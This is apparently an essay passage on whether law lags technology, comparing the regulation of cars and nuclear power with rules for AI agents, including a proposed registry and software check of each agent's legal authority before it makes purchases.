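The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield argues in *Runaway Technology* that law need not fall behind. Fairfield regards law as a social technology for adapting to change and thinks it is often ahead of machines. The 1999 model law on contracts made by software is a good example, though its rule on mistakes is now outdated, which shows that laws written early can age badly.

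### Four problems instead of one lag

Bennett Moses objects to the image of law losing a race with technology because it assumes that each is at some measurable stage of progress, and she finds nothing in the literature to justify this. A technology matters for law if it makes new kinds of conduct possible. An electric can opener doesn't, so it needs no statute. A technology that affects the law tends to raise one or more of four problems, and the history of cars and agents contains examples of each.

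| Problem | Example from cars | Example from agents |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct may need a special rule | Driving tests | A standard for authority passed through several agents |
| Nobody is sure how an old rule applies | Whether a car counted as a dangerous product | Whether a payment by the customer's agent is authorised |
| An old rule covers too much or too little | Britain's 4-mile-an-hour limit for road locomotives | A right to cancel mistaken orders that misses the agent's own mistakes |
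| The reason for an old rule has gone | Privity, which suited sales by local craftsmen | Fraud checks that assume an automated order is suspect |

This account's main advantage is that it points to remedies. A court can settle an uncertainty in one decision, while a special rule may need a legislature and a new agency. The account also explains how agent shopping can have one rule that arrived decades early while another is still missing, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all law moves at the same pace.

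Sometimes the law doesn't need to change to cover a new technology. Bennett Moses retells a story about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because no law dealt specifically with churns. Lawyers already apply existing law to AI agents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, and Blycha and colleagues note that the claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition.

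Lawmakers can't solve these problems by drafting more carefully. Someone drafting a ban on vehicles in a park can specify whether it covers bicycles, but not whether it covers a machine nobody has imagined. Bennett Moses therefore puts less faith in "technology-neutral" statutes than in courts, agencies and law reform bodies that can keep adjusting the rules. NHTSA's 2021 order on automated vehicles supports her view, since the agency issued it under a general power from 1966.

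Her account has two weaknesses as a replacement for Ogburn's. First, it concentrates on legal needs that arise because a technology makes something new possible, and sets aside those that build up through wider social and economic effects. The need for compulsory car insurance was largely of the second kind, because uninsured drivers became a public problem as their numbers grew from a few to millions. Second, treating the problems separately can hide a shared cause. Permissions, liability and logs all suffer because nobody can reliably tell which agent acted for whom, so the lack of one system for identifying agents and whom they act for can delay several rules at once. Ogburn's six causes of delay are still useful for asking why such a system is missing.

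### Legal checks inside the software

Blycha and colleagues propose to reduce the delay between rule and enforcement by making software check an agent's legal authority before each important act. They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Their proposed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would work roughly like this for the company that sends four people to Oslo:

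1. An independent public registry records the booking agent and links it to the company.
2. The company attaches a machine-readable legal document that sets the agent's powers, such as flights only, four passengers and no more than $2,000.
3. The agent carries proof of these powers and shows it to the travel agency's system.
4. When the agent tries to buy 40 tickets, a program compares the order with the document and blocks it.
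5. The system records the decision, and the company can revoke the agent's authority at any time.

The document could also refer to whatever laws are in force when the agent acts. An amended rule might then apply to the agent's next purchase, without waiting for thousands of companies to read it and rewrite their software.

There is demand for something like this. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley said banks block outside agents because they have no agreed way to verify an agent, establish what the customer has authorised or decide who is liable. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it was unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind its user.

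The speed limiter that Cincinnati's petitioners wanted in every car was a similar idea. But speed is easier to measure than compliance with many legal duties. Software can compare 40 tickets with a limit of four, but applying a duty to act "reasonably" requires a judgement, which may be wrong or open to manipulation. The check would also have allowed the Oslo order if nobody had thought to limit the number of passengers.

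Adoption is another obstacle, because the reduction in harm depends on how many participants register, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. They want governments to run the registry, which would probably require legislation and agreement between countries, so a system meant to shorten legal delays would itself face one. They were still running simulations to compare agents under their system with agents under existing controls, and planned to publish the results separately.

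### Nuclear power as a check on the choice of precedent

The car is a well-known case of lag, so choosing it as the precedent favours the conclusion that rules for AI agents will lag too. In the United States, the main rules on licensing and liability for nuclear power came before its commercial use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under federal control, and a 1954 act let private companies own reactors if they had a federal licence. In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act on compensation for accidents. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity that December.

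This was possible partly because the government had developed the technology for weapons and already controlled the materials. Reactors were also few, expensive and impossible to hide, and people could easily imagine a disaster. Companies wanted a liability law too, because private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor and an accident could cost far more. The act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined amount. Car owners, by contrast, could start driving before anyone had solved the insurance problem.

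Rules that come early can still be poor or incomplete. Under the liability cap, victims of a very large accident would have depended on Congress for further help. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its nuclear power stations, so one part of the adjustment has lagged for more than half a century.

AI agents share features with both nuclear power and cars. As with nuclear power, few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and governments can find those companies. But millions of people can use the models cheaply for ordinary purposes, as they use cars. If the comparison holds, controls on developers could arrive early, while rules for deployers could take longer, as they did for cars.
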